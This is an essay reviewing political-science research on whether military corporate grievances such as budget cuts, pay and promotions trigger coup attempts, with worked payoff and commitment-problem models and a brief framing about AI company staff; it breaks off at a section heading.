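# Military corporate grievances as triggers of coup attempts, and what they suggest about AI staff

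## What is a corporate grievance, and what counts as a coup attempt?

A military coup is an attempt by soldiers to remove a government by force or the threat of force. Coup leaders usually explain their actions by the state of the nation, but some coups closely follow a dispute over the army's own money, promotions, command or, occasionally, existence. Political scientists call this kind of complaint a corporate grievance, where "corporate" means that the complaint belongs to the armed forces as a body.

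An early example is the Syrian coup of March 1949, when Husni al-Za'im, the army's chief of staff, overthrew the civilian government. The army had just done badly in the war in Palestine, people were mocking it for the defeat, and officers then heard a rumour that the government meant to cut military spending. Finer (1962), in *The Man on Horseback*, a classic study of military intervention in politics, counts both the mockery and the rumour among the coup's triggers. The army had an institutional complaint shortly before the coup, but whether the complaint caused the coup is harder to establish, and depends a good deal on how one defines "coup" and "corporate".

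### The definition of a coup attempt

Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* gives a widely used definition of a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to unseat the sitting chief executive. Military pressure forced out the cabinet of the Argentine president Frondizi in 1959, but this does not count because Frondizi himself stayed in office. The fall of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979 does not count because the Tanzanian army brought it about. Iran in 1953 does count, despite the CIA's involvement, because Iranians carried out the overthrow. A Thai general bluntly advised his prime minister to resign in 2008, but this does not count because he broke no law.

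Powell and Thyne count coup attempts by civilians as well as by soldiers. For example, Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power in 1962 and failed because the army would not back him. Powell and Thyne include such cases because civilians often start an attempt and the military decides later whether it will succeed, so counting only attempts by soldiers would overrepresent the successes. This reasoning is sound, but it means that some attempts on their list may not have been motivated by any officer's grievance.

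The definition excludes plots and rumours, because the press misses many real plots and governments have reason to invent others as an excuse for repression. A coup attempt doesn't have to involve bloodshed. It succeeds if the people behind it hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet coup of 1991 counts as a failure because it removed Gorbachev for only three days.

To build their list, Powell and Thyne merged fourteen earlier ones and searched news archives for the events that remained in doubt. Of the 1,259 alleged coups they checked, roughly 800 did not meet the definition. They found no evidence that some had happened, and others were plots that never got under way or offensives by rebels. The final list, which includes a few additions, has 457 attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed. Africa had 169 attempts, the Americas 145 and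 Europe 12. Attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s and have become rarer since.

Powell and Thyne's list records what plotters did but not why, and they are wary of trying to determine motives. They considered counting a coup as successful only if the conspirators installed a government of their own choosing. They rejected this rule partly because it would require knowing the conspirators' motives, which coup leaders nearly always present as concern for democracy and freedom.

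Much of military politics also falls outside the definition. Finer studied the broader category of "intervention", which he divided into four levels. In ascending order, officers use ordinary influence on ministers, threaten them with some sanction (which he calls blackmail), replace one civilian government with another, or replace civilian rule with military rule. Field Marshal Montgomery claimed in his memoirs that he had got the military members of Britain's Army Council to agree to resign together if the cabinet set national service at less than eighteen months. The minister concerned denied it. If it happened, the officers were pressing a corporate grievance hard, but no list of coups would include it. Coup data therefore can't be used to tell an army that gets its way by threats from one that has no grievances.

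### Whose interest is it?

Finer divides soldiers' motives into national interest and sectional interest. Officers almost everywhere claim to guard the national interest, and he accepts that some are sincere. The Brazilian general who seized Rio de Janeiro in 1955, for example, did so to make sure that the elected president could take office, which he did. Sectional interest can be that of four things: a class, a region, the armed forces as a corporation, or the individual officer. Class feeling set Japanese junior officers of the 1930s, many of them from farming and shopkeeping families, against the great industrial houses. Region mattered in pre-war Yugoslavia, where 161 of the 165 generals on active service in 1938 were Serbs and the army propped up an anti-Croat monarchy. His example of individual interest is Spain, which in 1931 had 21,000 officers for some 200,000 men. Pay was poor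 and promotion was slow, so a captain with a family could see how a change of government might benefit him.

On Finer's account, an army's corporate interest grows out of its professional training. Armies train people apart from the rest of society for a special task, and those people tend to conclude that only they can judge how many soldiers the country needs, whom to recruit and how to arm them. Samuel Huntington had argued that this kind of professionalism keeps soldiers out of politics, but Finer thought it often pushes them in, because the government also has to decide those questions.

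Eric Nordlinger claimed in *Soldiers in Politics* (1977) that most coups serve the corporate interest at least in part. He broke that interest down further into an adequate budget, autonomy in running the forces' internal affairs, the absence of rival armed bodies, and the survival of the institution itself. Governments do sometimes abolish armies. José Figueres, who led a successful revolt in Costa Rica in 1948, dissolved the army and replaced it with a police force of 1,000 men.

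An interest of this kind is always present, but a grievance also requires an event, or at least the rumour of one, that lets officers say the government has harmed the interest or is about to. The political scientist William Thompson used the term in roughly this sense in *Corporate Coup-Maker Grievances And Types Of Regime Targets*, where he looked for such motives in 229 military coups.

The Syrian case is hard to classify. A rumoured budget cut seems as corporate as a grievance can be, yet Finer discusses it under the self-interest of individual officers. This is understandable, because part of any military budget ends up as officers' pay, and he notes that both budgets and pay tend to rise sharply after a coup. An officer who defends the budget for the army's sake will act the same way as one who defends it for his own salary, and both will give the army's interest as their reason.

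Asking who stands to lose is easier than asking who is sincere. A grievance is corporate if the harm would fall on the armed forces as a whole, whoever is serving in them. It is factional if the harm would fall on one unit, one rank or one ethnic group of officers, and personal if it would fall on one man. Asking who stands to lose also discourages loose talk of what "the military" wants. The encyclopedia entry *Civil-Military Relations* likewise objects to the phrase in its title, because it suggests two organised groups bargaining with each other like labour and management.

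Suppose a company of privates has had no wages for four months. If the treasury has stopped paying the army, every soldier loses and the grievance is corporate. If the treasury paid and the colonels kept the money, the privates have a complaint against their own officers, but the army as an institution has no grievance against the government. In either case, soldiers who refuse orders until they are paid are mutineers, and they become coup-makers only if they try to remove the head of government. Powell and Thyne class a revolt by Nepalese police over inferior food rations as a mutiny, because the police never challenged the prime minister.

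A colonel whom the minister passes over for general has a personal grievance, even if he tells his friends it is an insult to the army. The grievance becomes corporate if the minister has started to promote officers by party membership, because every officer outside the party is then in the colonel's position. Real cases usually mix the two. When Syrian officers overthrew the dictator Shishakli in 1954, some of them envied a colleague who had risen too high, according to Finer. But Shishakli had also been purging the officer corps, which frightened officers who did not envy him.

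A presidential guard's grievance is the kind most likely to be mistaken for a corporate grievance. If a new president plans to disband the guard, its survival is at stake, and survival is the most serious item on Nordlinger's list. But the grievance is factional, because the regular army loses nothing. The army may well be delighted, since a separate guard is the sort of rival Nordlinger had in mind. The distinction matters because it affects what other soldiers will do. Officers who share a grievance have a reason to join a coup attempt or at least let it happen. If the guard marches on the palace to save itself, the rest of the army may have a reason to stop it.

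### Motive, opportunity and timing

Finer distinguishes officers' "disposition" to intervene from their "opportunity" to do so, since either can exist without the other. Disposition begins with the motives already described, which he considers necessary for intervention but not sufficient. Something has to turn them into a mood, perhaps a rebuff to the army's pride or the discovery that nobody can stop the army. Opportunity depends on external circumstances. It grows when a government relies on troops to fight a war or to hold down its own population, and when the public thinks better of the army than of the politicians.

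He says the army intervenes when it has both the disposition and the opportunity, and does nothing when it has neither. In Iraq in 1952, the army had only the opportunity. The authorities made General Mahmud prime minister to restore order after riots, and he did so and resigned two months later. Disposition alone produces failed risings, such as the Kapp Putsch of 1920 against the German republic, or General Sanjurjo's 1932 revolt in Spain, which Sanjurjo knew would fail but felt honour required him to attempt.

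The scheme is useful, but every example in its last category is an army, or part of one, that tried to intervene. The category leaves out officers who were just as angry but judged their chances poor and stayed in barracks, because they left no putsch to cite. There may be a great many of them. The claim that disposition and opportunity together always bring intervention has a related weakness, because historians tend to infer the disposition from the coup. Testing the claim would require evidence of what officers wanted that is independent of what they later did.

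The two factors can also have the same cause. A corrupt and incompetent government offends its officers and also loses the public support that might have protected it. In such a country, grievances and coups will tend to occur together even if the grievances do little to cause the coups.

A trigger sets off a coup attempt at a particular moment, whereas a lasting cause makes a country prone to attempts over years or decades. Spain in 1923 illustrates the difference. For years the country had been splitting between separatists and centralists, church and anti-clericals, and workers and employers, and no cabinet could survive without the army's support. In September General Primo de Rivera took power. His manifesto complained of murders, a falling currency and separatist propaganda, among other things. But parliament was also investigating the army's disastrous defeat in Morocco two years earlier,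 and Finer holds that the main reason for the coup, "or at least the timing of it", was to suppress that inquiry. The qualification about timing matters because the inquiry may explain why the general moved that month without explaining why a general could take over Spain at all. If parliament had dropped the inquiry, some other quarrel might have triggered a coup.

A grievance can be a lasting condition or a trigger. Twenty years of poor pay cannot by itself explain why officers rebelled on a particular day, but a rumour of new cuts can explain the timing.

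### Preceding, causing and predicting

To say that corporate grievances "lead to" coups is to run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that grievances precede coup attempts. Testing it means starting from the attempts and counting how many had a recent corporate complaint behind them. Syria in 1949 would count in favour. The difficulty is mostly in judging motives, and in not searching so hard that a complaint turns up every time, as it probably would in most armies.

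A stronger claim is that grievances cause the attempts, meaning that without the grievance, the attempt would have happened later or not at all. We can't establish this by starting from coups and looking back for grievances. A president who already suspects his generals may cut their budget or block their promotions because of that suspicion. If they then overthrow him, the older hostility could explain both the grievance and the coup. To test the claim, we have to compare armies that suffered the harm with similar armies that did not.

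The remaining claim is that grievances help to predict attempts. Testing it means starting from the grievances and counting how many were not followed by an attempt. This claim matters most to anyone who hopes to apply the military record to other people who control something powerful, such as staff at the companies that train the most capable AI models. It can be false even if the claim about precedence is true. The 457 attempts average about seven and a half a year, or very roughly one for every twenty country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). Suppose, with invented figures, that a corporate grievance preceded 80 per cent of attempts but was also present in 40 per cent of all country-years. The chance of an attempt in a country-year with a grievance would then be 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent overall, and nine in ten country-years with a grievance would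 still pass without an attempt.

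## Why would a grievance lead officers to attempt a coup instead of bargaining?

Officers with a grievance usually have safer options than a coup. They can lobby the minister, brief a newspaper or threaten to resign, and they often get at least part of what they want. A coup attempt makes sense only if they expect to gain more from it than from further bargaining.

Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D’État?*, express this as a comparison of payoffs, a method they take from Gary Becker's economic theory of crime. A payoff is a number for how much the officers value an outcome. Call the chance of success p, the payoff of a successful coup B, the payoff of a failed one C, and the payoff of leaving things as they are S, which includes whatever the officers can get by bargaining. They attempt a coup if

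pB + (1 − p)C > S.

Solving for p gives the chance of success above which an attempt is worthwhile:

p* = (S − C)/(B − C).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 150, C is −50 and S is 100. Then p* is 150/200, or 0.75, and officers who think a coup has a lower chance of success than that don't attempt one. If a budget cut lowers S to 60, B stays the same, because a military government could restore the budget. The threshold falls to 110/200, or 0.55.

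The cut changes the decision only for armies whose chance of success is between 0.55 and 0.75. An army with a 0.8 chance would have rebelled even without the cut. For an army with a 0.3 chance, an attempt is worth 0.3 × 150 − 0.7 × 50 = 10, far below 60, so its officers complain but don't rebel. They would rebel only if the government took away more than nine-tenths of what they originally had.

Harsh punishment can offset the effect of a grievance. If the government shoots failed plotters instead of jailing them, and C falls to −200, the threshold after the cut is 260/350, or about 0.74, almost the same as before the cut. Gassebner and colleagues point out that most of the causes researchers have proposed for coups affect p, which a grievance may not change.

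### Greed and grievance

The threshold can also fall without any grievance. If the country strikes oil and B rises from 150 to about 223, p* drops from 0.75 to 0.55 even though the army's budget hasn't changed. In *Coup Traps*, Collier and Hoeffler (2005) call the pursuit of such prizes "greed" and the desire to right a wrong "grievance". In the rule, greed is a high B and grievance is a low S. An observer who sees only the coup can't tell them apart.

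Collier and Hoeffler distinguish between grievances shared by the whole nation, those of a group excluded from power, and those of the army itself, such as low pay. They expected an excluded group's grievances to cause rebellions more than coups, because such a group is unlikely to have many members in the army. So if grievances lead soldiers to attempt coups, they should be national grievances or the army's own.

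Collier and Hoeffler looked for evidence of both greed and grievance in records of African coups from 1960 to 2001, which covered 82 successful coups, 109 failed attempts and 145 plots that never became attempts. They found no clear evidence of either motive. Income from oil and other natural resources, which should tempt greedy officers, had no significant effect on the risk of a plot. Neither did political repression or income inequality, their most direct measures of grievance. Poor countries with slow growth did have more plots, but officers there may have few other ways to get rich, may be angry about the poverty, or may face a state too weak to stop them. Plots in poorer countries were also more likely to become attempts, and attempts there were more likely to succeed. Collier and Hoeffler favour state weakness as the explanation for this second pattern.

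We shouldn't read this as evidence against corporate grievances, because repression and inequality are mainly complaints of the population. The closest thing to an army complaint in their data is military spending per soldier, which had no significant effect. But they had that figure for only about a ninth of their observations, and it includes equipment such as fighter jets as well as pay. They described the result as work in progress.

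### Why a promise may not settle the dispute

The payoff rule explains when officers prefer a coup to the status quo, but not why the government doesn't offer them enough to prevent one. If an army has a p of 0.6 after the cut, an attempt is worth 70 to its officers, who now have 60. If the government gave back 15 of the 40 it took, they would have 75 and would do better to accept than to attempt a coup. The government would presumably give up 15 to avoid a coup. Since both sides would gain from a deal, something must be preventing one.

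One reason is that the officers may not trust the government to keep its side of a bargain. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a promise fails to settle a dispute because the person making it will later have reason to break it. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010) built a mathematical model around this problem in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*.

In their model, a rich elite creates an army to repress the rest of the population. If repression fails, an elected government takes over and inherits the army, which it doesn't need but can't disband for one period, say a year. Everyone knows the government will disband the army as soon as it can, and that the soldiers will then become ordinary workers. The soldiers can attempt a coup during that year. If they win, they collect as much tax as they can every year from then on and share the money among themselves. If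 they lose, they become ordinary workers, which was going to happen anyway, so they lose only that year's pay.

That year's pay is therefore all the government has to bargain with. Let m be a soldier's yearly income under military rule, a his yearly income as a worker, and d the weight he gives to next year's income relative to this year's. The smallest wage that prevents a coup is

w = p × (m − a) × d/(1 − d).

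The last fraction appears because a successful coup would bring in the extra income every year, and the government has to outbid all of that income at once. Suppose d is 0.9, which makes the fraction 9, and m is 150, a is 50 and p is 0.3. The government then has to pay each soldier 270, but it can raise at most 150 per soldier, the amount a military government would extract from the same taxpayers. So these soldiers attempt a coup. They expect to lose their status quo whatever they do, unlike the officers in the earlier example, who had the same chance of success but did not attempt one because they had a tolerable status quo to lose.

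By contrast, a regime that will go on needing its soldiers, such as the elite's own, can keep the same soldiers loyal for 72 a year, according to the formula Acemoglu and colleagues derive for that case. Soldiers and voters under the elected government could also both be better off with steady pay, if the soldiers could trust the government to continue it once it was free to stop. In the model, voters always prefer to buy the army off when they can afford to, which with these numbers is only when p is no higher than about 0.17.

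A foreign enemy makes the elected government safer from a coup, because the government needs the army for defence and soldiers therefore have reason to believe it will keep them. If the enemy has a one-in-ten chance of disappearing each year, the highest p at which the government can still buy off the army rises from about 0.17 to about 0.32, which is just enough to prevent the coup in the example.

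The soldiers in this model may be better paid than ever, and their grievance is entirely about the future. S in the payoff rule must likewise include what officers expect as well as what they have. A small cut can lower S a great deal if they expect more to follow. This may explain how a rumour of a cut could matter in Syria in 1949.

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a ruling elite that could pay for soldiers' loyalty but chooses not to. If a coup is possible only in some years, and the elite has to set wages before it knows which, it can prevent coups only by paying for loyalty every year. Under some conditions, the elite does better to pay nothing and accept the risk of a coup. It then understands the soldiers' grievance but has decided not to address it.

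It is hard to say which promises officers will believe. The forum post *A brief explanation of the Myanmar coup* raises the question of why white South Africans trusted the African National Congress to protect them under majority rule, when Myanmar's generals did not trust similar promises from the National League for Democracy, the party they overthrew in 2021. The post's tentative answer is that South Africa's National Party was losing control anyway, so trusting its opponents was the best option left. If that is right, the South African promises need not have been more credible than those in Myanmar, because the alternative to accepting them was worse.

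Rulers can also respond to the commitment problem by keeping the army too weak to need buying off. *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes* (Besley and Robinson 2010) studies civilian rulers who know that the army they build may later turn on them. As *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn* (Amegashie 2014) summarises its two-period model, a ruler who can commit to good pay in the second period pays soldiers enough to keep them loyal, but a ruler who can't make that commitment keeps the army too small to carry out a coup. In the payoff rule, the second ruler lowers p because he can't credibly raise S.

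Grievances are hard to measure by looking at budgets. An army may be small and neglected because its government feared a coup, and it may stay quiet because the neglect worked. Other governments respond to the same fear by spending more on the army.

### Acting before the power to act is gone

Officers who accept a pay cut this year keep their weapons and can still threaten the government next year, which gives it some reason to treat them decently. If the government disbanded the army, or split it up and gave its weapons to a rival force, the officers would also lose their ability to make that threat.

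Suppose an army with a p of 0.5 learns that the minister plans a pay cut that would lower S from 100 to 20. A coup attempt is worth 50 to the officers whether they make it now or later. They lose nothing by waiting to see whether he makes the cut, because if he backs down they keep their 100, and if he doesn't they can still attempt the coup.

Now suppose the minister plans to disband the army instead. This would also leave the officers with 20, but it would cut a later coup's chance of success to 0.05. An attempt would then be worth −40, so they would accept the 20. Waiting is better than attempting a coup now only if they think there is more than a three-in-eight chance that he will back down, since 0.375 × 100 + 0.625 × 20 = 50, the value of an attempt now. The minister could offer them generous pensions to go quietly, but once the army was disbanded they would have no way to enforce that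 promise.

Two plans can thus harm officers equally but pose different risks to the government. Disbanding an army is dangerous between the announcement, or the leak, and the day the soldiers hand in their weapons. The risk is also lower if the army is already too weak to resist. Civil war had decimated Costa Rica's army before the government dissolved it, as Acemoglu and colleagues note, so its officers presumably had little chance of stopping the reform.

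Theories of pre-emptive war use similar reasoning. Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014), in *Growth, Import Dependence and War*, summarise the usual prediction that a leading country may attack a rival that is catching up, because the rival can't commit to not using its strength later. But they point out that in 1941 Japan, the country catching up, attacked the West. So we can't assume that the side with the most power to lose will always move first.

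### How realistic are the assumptions?

The discussion so far has treated the army as one person. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a single commander decides for all the soldiers, who then share the proceeds equally. Amegashie acknowledges that such models, including his own, assume each group has already solved the problem of acting together.

Even soldiers who could easily act together might not all want a coup, because some may gain much less from it than others. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) observe in a review of research on military rule that it can mean rule by one strongman whom his fellow officers can't restrain. Suppose a successful coup is worth 150 to the general who would become president but only 80 to a captain. After the cut in the first example, the general's threshold is 0.55 and the captain's is about 0.85. If p is 0.7, the general wants a coup and the captain doesn't,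 although both suffered the same cut.

The models also assume that everyone knows the odds, but officers who want concessions have a reason to exaggerate their strength, and ministers have a reason to discount what they say. Take the earlier example of the army with an S of 60. If p is 0.3, the officers are bluffing and the government can ignore them. If p is 0.6, an attempt is worth 70 to them and the government needs to give something back. A government that wrongly believes the lower figure will offer nothing and face a coup that a small concession would have prevented. This coup involves no commitment problem, and better information would have prevented it, whereas the doomed army attempts a coup even though everybody already knows the odds.

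Acemoglu and colleagues also assume a light punishment for failed plotters. The government in their model can withhold a year's pay but cannot otherwise punish former soldiers, whereas real governments jail, exile and execute them. In the example where the government needed to pay 270 but could afford only 150, a punishment as bad for each soldier as losing about four years of a worker's income would lower the necessary wage to 150. The commitment problem would remain, but it would cause fewer coups.

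The model's assumption that soldiers care only about income is harder to test. It leads Acemoglu and colleagues to predict that natural resources make coups against new democracies harder to prevent, because there is more to seize. Collier and Hoeffler found no effect of resource income on coups in Africa, which is mild evidence against the prediction, though they studied governments of every kind, not only new democracies.

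Some officers plainly care about other things, as General Sanjurjo did when he launched his hopeless revolt. The payoff rule fits his revolt if we say that he valued an honourable failure more than a quiet life, so that his C was higher than his S. But if we infer the payoffs from the coup, the rule will fit any coup, which is also the weakness of Finer's scheme.

Motives other than money can also hold officers back. Collier and Hoeffler think the main barrier to a coup is usually the army's loyalty, either because soldiers regard a coup as illegitimate or because the government has given them a share in the benefits of power. A successful coup weakens the first kind of loyalty, since the new rulers can hardly claim that seizing power is wrong. They therefore expected one coup to make others more likely, and they found that doubling the time since the last plot reduced the risk of another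 by about 63 per cent. This fits their account, but Gassebner and colleagues explain such a pattern differently, arguing that a recent coup shows officers they can organise one. That would raise p even if nobody's loyalty had changed.

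## How can researchers tell what coup-makers wanted?

Researchers can't infer officers' motives from the coup itself, so they need separate evidence. In *Military Motivations in the Seizure of Power*, Needler (1975) listed four standard ways of studying coups in Latin America. Three compare regions, countries or periods to see what tends to accompany frequent coups, without addressing motive. The fourth examines the officers' motives, using either their own statements or the views of well-informed observers.

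### Thompson's count

In *The Grievances of Military Coup-Makers* (1973), William Thompson tried to identify from the outside the complaint behind each military coup between 1946 and 1970, whether or not it succeeded. He used a method political scientists call coding, in which a researcher assigns each event to one of a fixed set of categories and then counts the cases in each.

Kanchanasuwon explains in *An Empirical Study of the Causes of Military Coups* (1988) that Thompson mainly divided grievances into "corporate" and "not-so-corporate" ones. Some corporate grievances concern the army's position, meaning its autonomy, hierarchy, cohesion, honour, political standing or monopoly (presumably of armed force). Others concern scarce resources, meaning pay, promotions and appointments, the budget, and military policy in general. The not-so-corporate grievances are quarrels between military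 factions, the "adjustment of personnel", and a remainder that Thompson called the "societal residual".

The list of corporate grievances is long. Syria in 1949 would count under both honour, because of the public mockery, and budget, because of the rumoured cut. The list may also include some personal grievances, since a colonel who rebels because he wants to be a general has a complaint about promotions.

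The classification also depends on what the coder reads. A coder who knew the Spanish coup of 1923 only from Primo de Rivera's manifesto would probably put it in the residual societal category, while one who also knew about the Morocco inquiry would put it under honour.

Thompson found that coups with a corporate element succeeded more often than others. This fits the idea that officers who share a grievance will join a coup or at least stand aside. But a coup's outcome may also affect how people describe it. After a failed coup, the surviving government usually gives the official account and has good reason to call the plotters an ambitious faction. A coder who relied on such accounts would find fewer corporate motives among failed plotters even if they had wanted the same things as successful ones.

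Kanchanasuwon does not report what share of the coups Thompson classed as corporate. Any such share would probably be too high for coup attempts in general because, as Powell and Thyne note, Thompson counted only coups by regular armed forces and left out attempts by civilians. The number of coups he counted is also uncertain. Kanchanasuwon gives 274 in 59 countries, but Thompson later used a list of 229 for the same years.

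That later study, *Corporate Coup-Maker Grievances And Types Of Regime Targets*, tested whether corporate motives are more common in coups against civilian governments than in coups against military ones, as one might expect, since a military government should look after the army. Thompson found no statistically significant difference worldwide, and only the Asian coups gave the idea real support.

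Perhaps armies fare no better under generals than under civilians. A general who has seized power has to worry that his colleagues will do the same, and he may purge or divide the army to stop them. Shishakli, himself an officer, alarmed the Syrian officer corps with his purges.

Coding errors may also have hidden a real difference. If corporate motives were behind 60 per cent of coups against civilian governments and 40 per cent of coups against military ones, and the coder got three cases in ten wrong, he would expect to count 54 per cent in the first group (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40) and 46 per cent in the second. With the 229 coups split evenly between the groups, a gap would have to be about 13 points to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so he would probably miss this 8-point one.

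The Asian result could be a fluke. If there were no real difference anywhere and Thompson tested five regions separately, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, the risk of at least one false positive would be about 23 per cent.

### What "partly" allows

Thompson's comparison of the two kinds of coup doesn't test Nordlinger's claim, which is about how common corporate motives are. If nine in ten coups of both kinds had a corporate motive, Thompson would have found no difference and Nordlinger would still be right.

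Nordlinger wrote that the defence or advancement of corporate interests "partly, primarily, or entirely" motivates the great majority of coups. Because of the word "partly", this could be true even if most coups had a different main motive. If a corporate motive was the only one in 10 of 100 coups, the main one in 20, a minor one in 50 and absent in 20, the claim would be true because 80 coups had a corporate motive. But in 70 of the 100, the officers would have cared more about something else.

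A partial motive may also have made no difference to what happened. In the earlier example of the payoff rule, an army with a 0.8 chance of success would have rebelled with or without the budget cut. Its officers could truthfully say that the cut was one of their reasons, and Nordlinger could count the coup as evidence for his view, but restoring the money would not have prevented it. Nearly all officers have some interest in their army's budget, so few coups would lack a corporate motive in this weak sense.

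Kanchanasuwon leaves out the qualification "partly" when he reports Nordlinger's conclusion that corporate interests motivate the great majority of coups. He also assumes at the outset that conspirators have "sufficient military grievances" whenever they stage a coup, and he counts anger at a civilian government's economic and administrative failures as one of these grievances. If we define grievances so broadly and assume they are always present, we learn nothing from finding one before a coup.

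### Asking the officers

Other researchers have studied fewer cases in more depth. *The Military Coup D'Etat as a Political Process* (Fitch, 1977) covers only Ecuador, from 1948 to 1966. For *Coup Theories and Officers' Motives* (1981), Horowitz studied a single plot and interviewed 23 of the people involved.

The plot took place in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, in January 1962. Army and police officers planned to detain the leaders of the elected government, dissolve parliament and install an interim civilian government under the governor-general. Someone betrayed them at the last moment and the plan collapsed. The state charged 31 officers and one senior civil servant.

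Abeywickrama (2015), in *Coup Theories & Officers’ Motives*, a review of Horowitz's book, lists the seven main reasons the plotters gave:

- unrest, strikes and a lack of discipline
- ethnic and religious discrimination
- the power of Felix Dias Bandaranaike, the prime minister's principal adviser
- the danger from left-wing parties
- the general state of the country
- political interference
- politicians pandering to the mob

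Most of the list is about the country. Only political interference and discrimination look like corporate grievances, and only to the extent that they affected the forces themselves. Nordlinger could still count the plot as partly corporate, but a coder limited to one category might well choose the societal residual.

The army and the police also had different complaints. Politicians interfered in routine police work, and the governing party had brought in an outsider as head of the police, whom senior officers considered incompetent. The army had mostly avoided such interference. Its officers complained that the government kept using soldiers to run public services during strikes and to deal with unrest, which they saw as a job for the police. The police had the stronger complaint about control of their own institution, but the plot began in the army. Its plotters brought in police officers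 later because they needed a force with a presence throughout the country.

The two principal leaders had little to gain personally, according to Abeywickrama. Colonel Maurice de Mel was in line to command the army anyway, and Colonel F. C. de Saram had a successful law practice and no interest in promotion. Personal loyalty to the leaders strongly motivated some of the younger officers. Consistent with this, 8 of the 16 regular army officers accused came from the artillery, where de Saram had commanded a regiment. An officer who joined out of loyalty may have had no grievance of his own. A count that gives each coup one motive can't record these differences between participants.

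Eight of the plotters gave Horowitz no reasons, two because they declined and six because they had died or left the country. It is also hard to know how far to trust those who did talk. The Privy Council in London, then the country's final court of appeal, had acquitted the convicted men in 1965, so they had less to fear from being frank by the time the book came out. But they had also had years to settle on a flattering version of events.

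Abeywickrama accepts much of Horowitz's account but thinks it plays down class. The plotters belonged to an English-speaking urban elite that was losing power to the rural majority and the left. They talked politics in exclusive clubs, and Colombo businessmen paid for their defence and offered them jobs after their release. On this reading, an officer who complained of indiscipline may have meant partly that people like him were no longer in charge. If he didn't separate the two grievances himself, no interviewer could have learned from him which mattered more.

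Horowitz found no hard evidence that the affair was a plot by Christian and Tamil officers against the Sinhala Buddhist majority, though many Sri Lankans have described it that way. Several of the plotters were Sinhala Buddhists. The interviews and the list of participants let him check the popular explanation against the plotters themselves.

Researchers have also interviewed officers in Africa. Ruth First used interviews for *Political Power in Africa and the Coup d'Etat*, which covers coups in Nigeria, Sudan and Ghana. Naunihal Singh interviewed many officers who had taken part in coups in Ghana, according to a War on the Rocks review of his work. Singh argues that a small group usually starts a coup and then tries to persuade the rest of the military that it will win. Many officers go along with it to keep the army united and avoid bloodshed. Keeping the army united is a corporate interest,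 but these officers may have had no complaint against the government before the coup began. Asking them why they supported it could therefore reveal a corporate motive but no corporate grievance.

### When officers have reasons to mislead

Coup-makers choose their public justifications to suit an audience. The junior officers who took power in Gambia's 1994 coup promised "real democracy", accountability and transparency. The political scientist Abdoulaye Saine thought they had borrowed this language from the IMF and the World Bank and did not mean it.

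Coup-makers' statements about their motives could bias a count of corporate motives in either direction. Officers are happy to say they acted for the nation, less willing to say they acted for the army's budget, and hardly ever willing to admit they wanted a better job. Corporate motives may therefore look rarer than they are, if officers who care mostly about the budget talk about the nation, or more common, if officers who care mostly about their own careers talk about the army. A statement is more convincing if it embarrasses the person who makes it, so a general who admits that he wanted to be president is probably telling the truth.

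Officers under arrest have different incentives. In Thailand in 1981, 52 members of the Young Turks faction attempted a coup and failed. They spent five weeks in detention, took part in an apology ceremony and went back to the army. We shouldn't rely much on an explanation an officer gives while hoping for such clemency. In Ceylon, the Privy Council found that parliament had passed a special law to convict the plotters and had denied them a fair trial. Some evidence about the plot comes from the courts, so historians have to allow for that unfairness too.

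Officers writing memoirs no longer face an immediate threat of punishment, but they usually want to look important or principled. Montgomery's disputed story about the Army Council made him look both.

Evidence from before a coup is usually better, because nobody yet has an outcome to justify. Officers may have petitioned the minister about pay, or a diplomat may have reported what they were saying in private. Such records can at least show that a grievance existed before the coup, although armies that never rebel also complain about pay. The records are more informative if the government then gave way. If the minister withdrew a budget cut and the officers went ahead anyway, the cut was probably not their main reason, unless they expected him to bring it back.

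### Judging motives by later conduct

Some inferences about motive rest on what coup-makers did in power. Doubling the defence budget might suggest that they wanted the money all along, but a general who seized power for another reason might also raise soldiers' pay because he feared a second coup. One who did want more money for the army might find the treasury empty. It is also unclear whether spending reliably rises after a coup. Finer thought it did, but Thompson found no significant effect in 22 successful coups between 1946 and 1966, according to Kanchanasuwon. About half of all attempts fail, leaving no conduct in power to examine.

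Researchers could have two coders separately classify the same coups by motive, using only records from before each coup. The coders would need to agree more often than chance predicts. If each attributed 80 per cent of coups to corporate grievances at random, they would still agree on 68 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Even strong agreement would only show that they read the records the same way, and both could be wrong if the records were misleading.

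Kanchanasuwon decided that corporate interest was too difficult to measure across many countries, so his study of 109 developing countries from 1960 to 1985 used "military dominance" instead. He reasoned that an army that dominates other institutions is well placed to act on its grievances, and he found that dominance was associated with more coups. But a dominant army has a better chance of success whatever its officers think of the government, which means a higher p in the payoff rule, so his result would look the same even if dominant armies had no more grievances than weak ones.

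## Do budget cuts and low pay precede coup attempts?

Motives are hard to observe, but governments publish budgets, which can be used to test whether armies rebel over money. If they do, coup attempts should be more common where the government spends little on the military or has recently cut military spending. The evidence for this is limited. Coups may be somewhat more likely when military spending is low relative to the size of the economy, but studies of many countries have found no reliable link between coup attempts and yearly cuts. Budget figures are also a poor guide to officers' pay, which may matter most to them.

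### Four measures of military money

Researchers use at least four measures of military spending, which can move in opposite directions. Total spending is what the government spends on its forces. The military burden is total spending as a share of national output. The yearly change is how much total spending rose or fell from the year before, and spending per soldier is total spending divided by the number of personnel.

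Suppose an economy produces 10 billion dollars a year and the government spends 200 million on an army of 40,000. The next year, output grows to 11 billion, the military budget to 210 million and the army to 50,000. Total spending has risen by 5 per cent, but the military burden, which is spending as a share of output, has fallen from 2 per cent to about 1.9. Spending per soldier has fallen from 5,000 dollars to 4,200. If prices rose by 8 per cent that year, total spending has also fallen in real terms. An officer and a minister could therefore honestly disagree about whether the budget was cut, because they were using different measures.

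None of these four figures measures pay, because all of them include equipment. They also don't capture grievances about the future. The rumour that alarmed Syrian officers in 1949 would not have appeared in any budget series, because the government had not yet cut anything.

### Do coups follow low budgets?

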